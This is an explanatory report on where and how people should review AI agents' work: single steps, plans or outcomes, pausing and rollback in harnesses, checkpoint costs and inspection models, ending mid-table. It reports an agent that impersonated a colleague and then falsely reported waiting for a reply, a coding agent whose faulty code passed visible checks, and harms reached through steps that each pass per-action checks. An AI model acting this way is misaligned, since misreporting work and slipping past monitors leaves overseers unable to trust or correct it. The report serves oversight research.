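# Supervising AI agents step by step: does editing, refusing or regenerating single steps improve oversight?

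## What an intervention point is and what better oversight would mean

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot shows this continuation to a person as an answer, but an agent's surrounding software, called the harness, executes it as an instruction, so a few words of output can delete a file, send a message or spend money. People who rely on agents therefore check their work. They can read the agent's plan before it starts, look at single steps while it runs, or judge the finished result. It is an open question which of these catches more mistakes and which gives better results.

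### Plans, steps, actions and traces

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon. The agent first writes a plan, a list of what it intends to do: (1) search for flights, (2) compare them, (3) choose a fare, (4) enter the passenger's details, (5) pay, (6) email the itinerary. Each item is a step. An action is one concrete operation, such as clicking a button or typing a surname into a box, and step 4 may take a dozen actions. After each action the agent observes the result and may revise its plan. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this cycle the backbone of the harness. Because the plan can change, the agent may later be following a different one from the one the traveller read at the start.

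The cycle leaves a trace, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems show this trace to the user. For the Lisbon trip, it could run to several pages, mostly about loading and scrolling.

The number of actions in a step depends on the system. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people in which one task was to book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and a return the same night. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, a call to a simulated service. A plan that put two actions into one step counted as faulty, because the agent might drop one of them. An agent that operates a real website with a mouse and keyboard needs many actions for the same step.

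An intervention point is a moment at which a person can change, stop or redirect the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues describe three common arrangements. The harness can pause before a consequential action and wait for approval, let the agent act and hold the result for inspection before going on, or leave the agent alone until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation. Engineers call a saved state of the agent and its workspace a checkpoint, a return to that state a rollback, and a pause for human review a review point. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) records developers also intervening before the agent starts, by setting limits on it and drafting plans with it, as well as watching it run and correcting its output afterwards.

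### How much to review at once

The designer of an intervention point has to decide how much work the reviewer judges at once (its granularity) and what the reviewer may do in response. From finest to coarsest, the reviewer can judge a single action, a step, a phase (a group of steps), the whole plan or the finished outcome. In outcome approval, the reviewer accepts or rejects only the finished result.

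Now suppose the agent swaps the day and month at step four, typing the passenger's date of birth as 12 March instead of 3 December.

| Unit reviewed | What the reviewer sees | The wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Six lines, the fourth reading "enter the passenger's details" | Absent, since the agent has typed nothing yet |
| Action | A request to type "12 March" into the birth date box, among dozens of other requests | Visible before it has any effect |
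| Step | The completed passenger form | Visible before payment, beside the name and passport number |
| Phase (steps four and five) | A paid booking | Visible after payment |
| Outcome | The emailed itinerary and receipt | Visible after payment, if the email lists passenger details |

If the designer had ended the phase before payment, phase review would have exposed the date in time. Coarse units make other mistakes easier to catch, such as a plan that never mentions checking when the conference opens. A reviewer can easily spot that gap in a six-line plan, but no single click will reveal it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes both weaknesses: a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level action, and a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

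The size of an action is also a poor guide to the damage it can do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click means little by itself but can still confirm a destructive operation. The click that sorts fares by price looks much like the click that pays. A typed command may do far more at once and yet be easier to audit. Zhu and Cai argue that if the agent asks about an irreversible action only after taking it, the person is notified but has no control.

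### What the reviewer may do

A reviewer can intervene in a step in four basic ways: refuse it, which blocks it; edit it by hand; regenerate it by having the agent produce it again, usually with a comment from the reviewer; or take over and do it themselves. A system is called mixed-initiative if the person and the machine can each propose, change and carry out parts of the work.

The interventions require different amounts of knowledge. Someone who only suspects that the birth date is wrong can refuse it, but they need to know the correct date to edit it. Regenerating the step also requires only a suspicion, but the agent may repeat the mistake or make a new one, so somebody has to check the second attempt. If the traveller takes over the form, they avoid the agent's typing errors but may make their own, and they have to do the work they wanted to hand off.

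He and colleagues gave participants several of these powers. During planning, people could add, delete, edit or split steps. During execution, they could let the proposed action proceed, send written feedback that made the agent propose again, or specify the action themselves. None of these three options simply blocked an action, so even a system with many controls may lack one of the four powers.

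A reviewer needs more than the power to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what it is doing), self-control and fitting intentions. The permitted interventions determine the reviewer's causal power, and granularity strongly affects epistemic access. For example, a reviewer who may edit anything but sees only the plan cannot correct the birth date.

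### What to measure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) likewise asks for a tangible effect on outcomes, and warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve them. Experiments rarely measure harm directly and instead use a few narrower measures.

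Two of them come from signal detection, the study of how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the overseer's job. The hit rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer catches. A false refusal is when the reviewer blocks or changes a step that was right. If 10 of 200 actions are wrong, a reviewer who stops 8 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 190 right ones has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false refusal rate of 10 percent. Because right actions are much more common, 19 of the 27 interruptions are needless. A reviewer who refuses everything has a hit rate of 100 percent, but the agent never completes its task, so a hit rate means little without the false refusal rate.

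Measuring the hit rate requires a deliberate test, because the approval log doesn't show which errors a reviewer missed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a careful approval and a rubber stamp look the same in a bare record of accept and reject decisions. As one remedy, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the approval requests and counting how many the overseers catch.

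Task success means that the work came out right, and whether it did depends on the scoring rule. A study by He and colleagues used a strict score, which required the agent's actions to match a reference sequence exactly, and a looser one, which allowed harmless extras such as an additional flight search. Review also takes time and effort. Researchers time the review and measure effort with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, in which people rate six things, including mental demand and frustration.

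Calibrated trust means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. For plans, He and colleagues scored it as follows:

calibrated trust = 1 if (trust = yes and plan quality = 5) or (trust = no and plan quality < 5); otherwise 0.

Experts rated plan quality from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct. This cut-off is severe because a plan that covers the whole task but lacks one detail earns a 4, and a participant who trusts it scores zero on that task. Three of the six tasks came with a correct plan, so a participant who trusted every unedited plan would score 50 percent without reading any of them.

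Finally, felt control is the reviewer's sense of steering the work, and only the reviewer can report it. Researchers often also measure a related feeling, the reviewer's confidence that the result is right.

An improvement in one of these measures may not improve the others. The traveller who approves forty actions may feel in charge and still overlook the wrong date. If she notices the error in the emailed itinerary, she has detected it, but she has already paid. If she notices it at step four and refuses to continue, she has prevented the harm but still has no ticket. Even if she corrects the date, her flight may land after the conference has closed.

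In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants failed to resolve the hidden defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Because they were reviewing finished code, the study doesn't show whether step review would have helped, but it does show that reviewers' confidence is not a reliable measure of whether they caught the defect. Review speed isn't a reliable measure either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display of an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

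### The case for reviewing steps

Errors in long tasks tend to start early but become visible much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs, all from systems in which several agents share a task, back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The median mistake occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and its first visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. They cite *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 traces of coding agents, as finding the same pattern. In 72 percent of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, which a person reading along could have found. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. The study doesn't show whether people would have noticed the evidence, since it had no human reviewers and a language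 model did the annotation.

Wang and colleagues retell a trace in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw the renaming could have stopped the agent before it wasted those turns, but the outcome alone would have shown only that the code never arrived.

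Early review also matters because some acts cannot be undone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight has to happen during the run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and the consequences may be costly or irreversible. Rollback is a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Regenerating a step could fail for the same reason if the reviewer leaves the faulty plan in place.

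Supporters of step review also expect errors to be easier to locate. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had an agent write code for a three-dimensional scene with a house, trees and cars, while a human evaluator saw only the rendered picture. The agent's collision check included the ground, so every tree and car appeared to collide with something and the program ran out of time before placing them. When told that objects were missing, the agent rewrote the check but left the house out of it, so objects overlapped. When told about the overlap, it put everything back in the check, including the ground. Three groups of ten runs, with increasingly detailed instructions, produced no successes. When the researchers added one line telling the agent to leave the ground out of the check, it succeeded within three rounds in all three tests. The experiment had one task and one evaluator,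 and the added line came from people who already knew the cause. It shows how useful information about the inner steps can be, but not whether an ordinary reviewer would find that information in a trace. Even trained annotators find that hard. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement on which steps were wrong reached 0.538 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### The case against it

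Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop looking at what they approve. Users also have to judge each action as an expert would while keeping the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions in mind, and the material arrives faster than anyone can read it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that too much oversight uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. In the Lisbon booking, the request to type a birth date looks like all the requests around it. If the traveller has approved thirty of those by then, she may well click "yes" even though the error is in front of her.

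The other objection would hold even for a tireless reviewer: single steps can hide the whole. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, consists of tasks built to this pattern:

harm(I) = false; harm(oᵢ) = false for every i; harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

Here I is the user's instruction and each o is one screen the agent sees. Neither the instruction nor any screen is harmful alone, and the harm is visible only when they are considered together. Suppose one page of the traveller's profile shows a passport that expires in June, and a page of the airline's site says that the destination requires six months' validity. A flight in May would break that rule, but neither page shows this alone, and the payment button looks ordinary. *SEAM* tests agents, but a person who sees one screen at a time faces the same difficulty. Agents can also reach a forbidden result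 through steps that each look permissible. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) treats such cumulative violations as the central weakness of checking action by action. Neither problem justifies waiting until the end to check. In *SEAM*, the damage happens at a final, irreversible confirmation, and outcome approval comes too late to prevent it.

Some proposals therefore have people review only some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve each action as tasks grow longer, and asks for human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk and reversibility. Users seem to lean the same way. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. For the Lisbon trip, the obvious place to stop is just before payment. The traveller has a last chance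 to notice the wrong birth date there if the agent shows the fare, the flight times and the passenger's details, but not if it only asks "Pay 240 euros?"

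## How systems pause, edit, regenerate and rewind an agent's steps

To let a traveller check her booking just before payment, the harness must stop the agent there, keep the half-finished booking intact while she reads, and then act on her answer. If she finds a mistake later, the harness has to take the agent back to an earlier point. Pausing and rewinding both depend on saved states, and small decisions about what to save and when to stop determine how much power the reviewer has.

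### The pause-and-resume cycle

The cycle starts when the agent's language model proposes an action, such as clicking "Pay". Before carrying it out, the harness uses a rule to check whether the action needs a person's consent. If it does, the harness saves the state of the run, shows the person the proposal and waits. It has to save the state because the person may not answer until the next morning, when the program may no longer be running. When the answer arrives, the harness loads the saved state and carries out the action, changes it or drops it.

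LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents, follows this order. According to LangChain's *add human in the loop*, a developer adds a component that saves the state after each step, marks where the run should stop, starts the run, and later resumes it with the person's answer. In an example from LangChain's *human in the loop*, the code stops before booking a hotel and shows the person the hotel's name. If the person accepts, the code books the hotel. If the person sends an edit, the code swaps in the new name and books that hotel without calling the language model again. Any other answer causes an error, so a developer who copied the example would have to add a way for the person to refuse.

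When a paused agent resumes, LangGraph reruns the whole node, meaning the block of code that contains the pause, instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If a node reserves a seat and then asks the traveller to approve the payment, it starts again from the top when she approves and reserves a second seat. LangChain therefore advises developers to put the pause at the start of a node or in a node of its own.

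Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five such libraries behave when a run stops and continues. The tests used fixed scripts and no language model, so any irregularity came from the library. CrewAI repeated completed work after a restore, contrary to its documentation. In LangGraph, when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, a single approval could trigger the approved action several times. This might happen if a web service received one click twice and handled both copies in parallel. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every competing process carried out the action. LangGraph also stored a second, different answer to the same pause and then ignored it, so a reviewer who approved a payment, went back to the pause and refused could see the run follow the approval again. Khan found this fault in all five LangGraph releases tested, and wrote a repair for the duplicated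 approvals that lets one process through and rejects the others. The tests show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do.

### Magentic-UI: a plan editor, a shared browser and a guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that offers several interventions in one interface. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent that operates a browser, writes code or handles files. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. Although a small computer program would be a more flexible format, the developers chose plain sentences because people find them easier to read.

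Before anything runs, the user can edit the plan's steps, ask for changes in a message, or have the Orchestrator regenerate the plan with or without feedback. The Orchestrator then shows an updated plan, and this repeats until the user accepts one. Unlike the hotel edit in LangGraph, an edit to the plan goes back through the language model, so the user has to check that the new version kept the edit.

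During execution, each step appears as a banner that shows the agent's actions and collapses when the step is complete. The user can pause at any time, write a correction, or take over the browser, which runs inside the interface and accepts the user's clicks. Afterwards, the interface asks the user to describe what changed, since the agent would otherwise continue with outdated information about the page. The Orchestrator can also hand a step to the user, for instance when a website asks visitors to prove they are human, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of that instruction by using the system informally, because they had no data on when to interrupt users.

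If the Orchestrator determines partway through that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and needs the user's approval before continuing. This helps keep the agent from drifting from the plan its user read, but only when the Orchestrator detects that it needs a new plan.

A separate guard checks individual actions. The developers labelled every type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it needs the user's approval, while scrolling never is, so it runs at once. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second language model judges whether each click needs approval. On an airline's website, nearly every important action is a click, including payment, so most of the protection depends on this model. If it wrongly lets a click through, the user gets no approval request and has no reason to check.

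The guard accepts only approval or refusal, so someone who wants to correct a proposed action has to refuse it and write to the agent, or take over the browser. Magentic-UI offers all four basic interventions, but at different levels of detail. Users can edit or regenerate the plan, refuse guarded actions, and take control of whatever is on the screen.

### AGDebugger: going back to an old message

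Magentic-UI saves its agents' state periodically so that a user can resume a session. AGDebugger, another Microsoft prototype, saves it far more often so that a developer can return to any point in a run. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues describe AGDebugger in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). They built it after interviewing five developers of multi-agent systems. The developers described runs of 50 to 100 or more long messages in which the agents made a reasonable plan, carried out the first few steps correctly and then got stuck. They wanted to retry from the last good point, but with their tools they had to restart from the beginning.

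The agents in these systems work together by sending each other messages. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before it processes each new message. When the user edits an old message, the tool loads the state from just before that message, puts the edited version in the queue and lets the agents continue. It keeps the original run and branches off, or "forks", a new session that shares all messages up to the edit. A user can also reset to an old message without changing it, to see whether the agents do better the second time.

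Epperson and colleagues tested the tool with 14 people at Microsoft who all had experience with language models. They chose two questions that their team of five agents consistently got wrong. One was how many times a certain baseball player had batted in the 1977 season, and the other was which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. The agents had exchanged 71 messages on the first question and 90 on the second before giving a wrong answer.

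In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs. They had 15 minutes for each, once with the full tool and once with a reduced version that did not let them go back. With the full tool, they read for about ten minutes on average before making their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit and reset messages, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. Six people are too few to rule out a difference, but there was no sign that rewinding helped them find errors.

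In the second part, eight other people each received one failed run and a list of the errors that the first group had found. They had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer by editing messages. Only two succeeded, but the participants rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average and said they learned from it how the agents worked. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading it. The rest shortened an instruction or changed the plan.

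Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that early edits work better because the model reads the whole conversation before it continues, so earlier messages may outweigh an edit made late in a long run. After several failed edits, one participant used capital letters to tell an agent not to summarise a page. Others wrote reasonable instructions that the browsing agent could not follow, such as visiting three websites in a row, because it could handle only one task per message.

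The study did not rerun the agents without editing for comparison, so the two successes may have been partly luck, although the agents' consistent failures on these questions make that less likely. The participants also had a list of errors to start from and knew that the original answer was wrong, advantages that a person supervising an agent at work usually lacks.

### What a change does to later steps

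If the traveller dislikes the fare the agent chooses at step three of the Lisbon booking, the effect on the other steps depends on how and when she intervenes.

| What the traveller does | Search and comparison (steps 1 and 2) | Passenger details, payment and email (steps 4 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the fare before the agent selects it | Remain valid | Cannot start until somebody chooses another fare |
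| Edits the choice before the agent selects it | Remain valid | Run for the first time, with her fare |
| Regenerates the choice | Remain valid | Wait for a new choice, which she has to check |
| Takes over and selects a fare herself | Remain valid | Run after the agent has read the changed page |
| Rewinds after step 4 and edits the choice | Remain valid if the fares on offer are still the same | The agent fills in the form again, and any correction she made to it is gone |

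The option in the last row repeats the most work. In LangGraph, according to LangChain's *use time travel*, a run that restarts from a checkpoint keeps the results of everything before it and executes everything after it again, including calls to the language model, requests to outside services and pauses for approval. The software doesn't work out which later steps depended on the change, so the agent retypes the traveller's date of birth, which has nothing to do with her fare, and may make a new mistake. Keeping the old form would save time, but it could carry over details from the old flight, such as a seat number. Rerunning every later step avoids that risk, but the reviewer has to check those steps again.

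The rerun can also turn out differently when nobody has edited anything. At each point, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation and usually draws one of them at random. Two runs from the same checkpoint can therefore diverge at any action, and each difference becomes part of the text that the model reads next. Small probabilities of divergence add up. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice at every action, the chance of retracing a path of twenty actions would be

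0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The outside world changes too: an airline may have sold the cheapest seats between the two runs.

This randomness makes regeneration useful to a reviewer, since a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. It also makes the effect of an edit hard to judge, because a run that improves after an edit may have improved by chance. Several participants in the AGDebugger study could not tell whether their changes had done anything. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times, which is practical for a developer with a test question but not for someone waiting for a flight booking.

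### What rollback can and cannot restore

The last row of the table applies only if the harness can restore the earlier state, and systems differ in how much of it they save. Some save only the conversation, while others also save the files the agent has changed or the programs it has started. AGDebugger saves what its developers call a good enough state. For the browsing agent, this includes the page's address and scroll position, but not the programs running inside the page or the records on the website's servers.

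If a rewind restores only some of an agent's changes, the project files on disk may no longer match the conversation. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that the rewind function restores files the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed by running commands.

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these gaps matter. The researchers replayed recorded runs of tasks that an agent had already solved, crashed each run at a random point and checked whether it still succeeded after recovery. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks through typed commands, 8 percent of one agent's runs and 13 percent of another's succeeded when only the conversation was restored. Restoring the files as well raised these figures to 42 and 28 percent. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the task depended on a program running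 in the background, which restoring files does not bring back. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing software, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every run. A live model can repair some of the damage itself, but in a smaller test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, it succeeded in only 34 percent of cases after the conversation and files were restored.

It is also hard to tell from an action's wording what a rollback would have to restore. Typed commands made up 60.4 percent of all tool calls in the traces that Wu and colleagues examined. A command that starts a script looks the same whether the script prints a line or rewrites a folder. This makes it harder for a reviewer to judge whether to approve the command, and harder to write a rule that decides when to ask the reviewer.

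Restoring even a perfect copy of the agent's computer doesn't undo the agent's effects on other systems. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) state in *DeltaBox* that their rollback system, one of the fastest, reverses nothing on remote machines. Downloading a file again after a rollback does no harm, but undoing an entry in somebody else's database needs outside help, such as a service that lets users cancel transactions. Epperson and colleagues give the example of a sent email, which nobody can unsend. A follow-up message can apologise and a refund can return a payment, but these are new actions that need the other party's cooperation, and they don't restore the earlier situation.

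Rolling back past such an action can add to the damage. Suppose the traveller sees the wrong birth date in the emailed itinerary and rewinds the agent to step four. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it corrects the form and pays again at step five. The traveller then has two tickets, one with the wrong birth date.

A pause before an action and an undo after it are therefore not interchangeable. A pause can prevent any kind of harm, including a wrong payment, but the agent has to wait, and the reviewer has to judge the action before seeing its result. An undo is useless for the payment, but it lets the agent keep working and gives the reviewer something to inspect, such as a rewritten file or a failed test. For a programmer whose agent is rearranging code on a private copy, the undo may well be better, since it avoids many requests for approval and makes mistakes easier to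 see.

A harness can combine the two by holding back any output that would leave the machine, which Dong and colleagues list as one possible remedy. The agent would write the email, fill in the form and prepare the payment, but the harness would release them only after the reviewer had seen the finished work. This gives the reviewer a result to inspect while every step is still reversible. It fails when the agent needs an outside reply to continue, such as a booking number that an airline issues only after payment.

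### What a saved state is worth

Saving a state takes time and storage, so developers also want to know how often it pays. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, measured this by running the same failure twice. In one version, the harness saved a checkpoint at a given point, the run crashed one step later, and the agent recovered from the checkpoint. In the other, the harness skipped that checkpoint, and the agent had to recover from the previous one or start over. The value of the checkpoint is the difference in cost:

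A = J(skip) − J(checkpoint)

J is the time the agent needs to recover and finish, plus the time spent creating the checkpoint if there was one. If A is positive, the checkpoint saved more time than it took to create.

The researchers ran Codex, a coding agent using GPT-5.4, on twelve software repair tasks from SWE-bench. Each run had only three or four steps, though a step could contain dozens of actions. The researchers tested one early and one late checkpoint per task, repeated each comparison two or three times in random order, and collected 53 pairs. The main results cover the ten tasks the agent solved.

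| Checkpoint | Work it protected | Recovery with it | Recovery without it | Time saved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First one, compared with none | 156.5 s | 100.8 s | 200.8 s | 100.0 s (72.4 to 131.1) |
| Another one, a step later | 41.8 s | 100.6 s | 99.5 s | −1.1 s (−9.5 to 8.4) |
| Both pooled | | 100.7 s | 150.2 s | 49.4 s (34.1 to 65.5) |

The first checkpoint accounted for the whole gain, so the pooled figure of 49.4 seconds per task describes neither case well. The additional checkpoint preserved 41.8 seconds of work but saved no time. Creating a checkpoint took about 4.4 seconds, so even one created instantly would have saved only about three seconds at that point. This is because a restored agent reads the situation and works out afresh what to do, rather than replaying the work it lost. That took about 100 seconds from either checkpoint. Common formulas for spacing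 checkpoints assume instead that the time saved nearly equals the work protected.

The agent's own ratings of each step's importance were not a useful guide either. In the first-checkpoint comparisons, they tended to be lower where the checkpoint saved more time (a correlation of −0.58), though with ten tasks this may be chance. The number of tool calls in the step predicted the time saved much better.

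Akewar and Ranjan advise developers with workloads like theirs to save one checkpoint at the first safe point and to be sceptical of more. However, their runs were short, and the first step contained about 74 percent of the work, so a later checkpoint could save little more. They also measured recovery from crashes, where the work done before the crash was worth keeping. A reviewer rewinds because some of the work is wrong, and so needs a checkpoint from before the mistake. If the agent goes wrong in its second step, a checkpoint after the first step is ideal, but one after the second preserves the error. Since nobody knows where a mistake will occur, a reviewer may benefit from many checkpoints, even if most of them would save no time after a crash.

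Saving that many states used to slow agents down. When Wu and colleagues ran 96 agents on one machine, each in its own sandbox (an isolated environment that looks to the agent like a complete computer), saving everything after every exchange with the model made one agent's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab avoids most of this work by checking what each exchange changes in the sandbox. More than 75 percent of exchanges left nothing to save, often because the agent had only read a file. When something does change, Crab saves only the affected part, while the agent waits for the model's next reply. It recovered correctly from every crash in the tests and added at most 1.9 percent to the running time. It also caught every change it needed to save in 2,063 exchanges that the researchers had labelled by hand.

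DeltaBox speeds up each save by storing only what changed. Between steps, an agent typically changes about 12 percent of the memory its programs use and a tiny fraction of its files. DeltaBox also keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts a duplicate of that copy when somebody wants to go back. Dong and colleagues measured 10.83 milliseconds for an average checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds for a rollback, compared with 1,072 and 425 milliseconds for E2B, an existing sandbox system, on the same kind of work. At that speed, a harness can save a state before every action. The remaining delay in a rewind comes from the agent redoing its work and from the reviewer finding the right place to go back to. The reviewer's part can take minutes, as with AGDebugger's first group, who spent ten minutes reading before they tried anything.

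Fast rollback may also save agents time on some repairs. Wu and colleagues examined a run in which an agent spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing its mistakes, and about three minutes of that work went to a program that would not shut down. They estimated from the recorded trace that replacing these repairs with rollbacks would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds, but no agent performed the shorter run.

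Several groups now offer the same operations as a general service for agents. *Planarian* (2026) provides snapshots, rollback and forks for sandboxes, and DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) describes StateFork, a tool that lets an agent try several fixes from the same starting point and keep the best. When regenerating a step, a reviewer could then compare two finished attempts side by side instead of rejecting one and hoping for a better one. That would suit a programmer choosing between two repairs, but if the traveller's agent tried two fares this way, she would end up buying both if neither branch stopped before payment.

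## What mathematical models say about where to place checks

Now that saving a state takes so few resources, the main limit on how often a person can step in is their time and attention. Mathematicians and engineers were studying how to allocate limited checking long before AI agents existed, first for factories and then for large computers. Their answers differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about the checker.

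### Twenty steps and a reviewer who misses half the errors

Suppose an agent carries out a task in 20 steps, and each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668,

so about 33 percent of runs contain at least one error. Now add a reviewer with a hit rate of 50 percent. Suppose that somebody properly repairs whatever the reviewer catches, and that any error the reviewer misses spoils the result.

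Under step review, each step has a 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses. The share of runs that stay faulty is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182, or 18 percent.

Under outcome review, the reviewer sees only the finished work and rejects half of the faulty runs. The share that stays faulty is

0.332 × 0.5 ≈ 0.166, or 17 percent.

The small difference comes from the 6 percent of runs that contain two or more errors. A step reviewer has to catch every error in such a run, but an outcome reviewer only has to reject the run once, because the repair then fixes all of them. If the outcome reviewer instead fixes only the errors they notice, with a 50 percent chance of noticing each one, the two methods leave the same share of faulty runs.

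Checking more often therefore doesn't find more errors by itself. Step review also needs a higher hit rate, which in this example must exceed about 55 percent to beat an outcome reviewer who catches half the errors. At 80 percent, only 8 percent of runs would stay faulty. Which method has the higher hit rate probably depends on the error, because a wrong birth date is easier to spot on the passenger form and a badly timed flight is easier to spot in the itinerary.

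Step review also reduces rework and lets the reviewer stop an irreversible act. In a faulty run, the first error occurs on average at about step 10, so an agent that learns of it at the end has to redo about 11 steps. Under step review, it redoes one. Suppose the agent makes an irreversible payment at step 10. Without earlier review, it has made an error by then in 18 percent of runs. Checking each of the first ten steps before it takes effect lowers that figure to 10 percent, but a single review of everything up to the payment, with the same hit rate, lowers it to 9 percent. For preventing this harm, the position of the check matters more than the number of checks.

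The step reviewer also makes more needless interruptions. At a false refusal rate of 10 percent, they block about two right steps in every run, whereas an outcome reviewer rejects a good result about once in fifteen runs. These refusals can introduce errors if the agent regenerates the blocked step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the chance that a step is wrong once the checker has finally accepted it:

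q = εm / ((1 − ε)(1 − f) + εm)

Here ε is the chance that an attempt is wrong, m is the share of wrong attempts the checker accepts, and f is the share of correct attempts it refuses. With ε = 0.02, m = 0.5 and f = 0.1, q is about 1.1 percent, and 20 percent of 20-step runs are faulty instead of 18 percent. The increase comes mainly from correct steps that the checker refuses, since the replacement may be wrong and still be accepted. If each step had to pass two independent checks, 12 percent of runs would be faulty. One person reading the same step twice is unlikely to provide two independent checks, because whatever misled them the first time may mislead them again.

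### Inspecting a production line

A factory line resembles an agent's run because a defect can enter at any stage and reach the finished product. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, an early paper on where to inspect a production line, assumes, like the 20-step model, that each stage creates defects independently and with a known probability.

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let the planner choose both where to inspect and what share of the items to inspect there. They used dynamic programming, which breaks a sequence of decisions into stages and reuses the best solution for each part, to find the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the cheapest plan is always an extreme point of the range of possible plans. In the simplest case, the factory inspects either every item at a given stage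 or none, because the items are alike and each inspection costs the same, so inspecting is either worth the cost for all of them or for none.

By 1986, when Raz surveyed the field, researchers had extended the models to several inspection stations and varying costs, according to *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026). Some models also allowed for inspectors who make mistakes. When inspection is imperfect, the best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* shows that this pattern does not always hold. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random.

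When a reviewer tires, the share of errors they catch depends on how much they have already inspected, and so on the schedule itself. Each extra check makes the later ones less effective, so the next inspection can't be assumed to be worth as much as the last, and a planner can't decide whether a check is worthwhile without considering the others.

Rare errors may cause a similar problem. *The Two Inspector Problem* describes a "fault rate effect", in which human inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each reinspection, probably because fewer defects remain to be found. In the 20-step model, one finished run in three is faulty but only one step in fifty is wrong. If the effect carries over to agents, it would lower the hit rate of step review more than that of reviewing finished runs.

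The table shows how a reviewer's tiredness could affect the results in the 20-step model. The reviewer who tires starts with a hit rate of 80 percent, which falls by three percentage points with every review. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| When the reviewer checks | Reviews per run | Runs left faulty, constant 50% hit rate | Runs left faulty, tiring reviewer | Steps redone after a caught error |
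|---|---|---|---|---|
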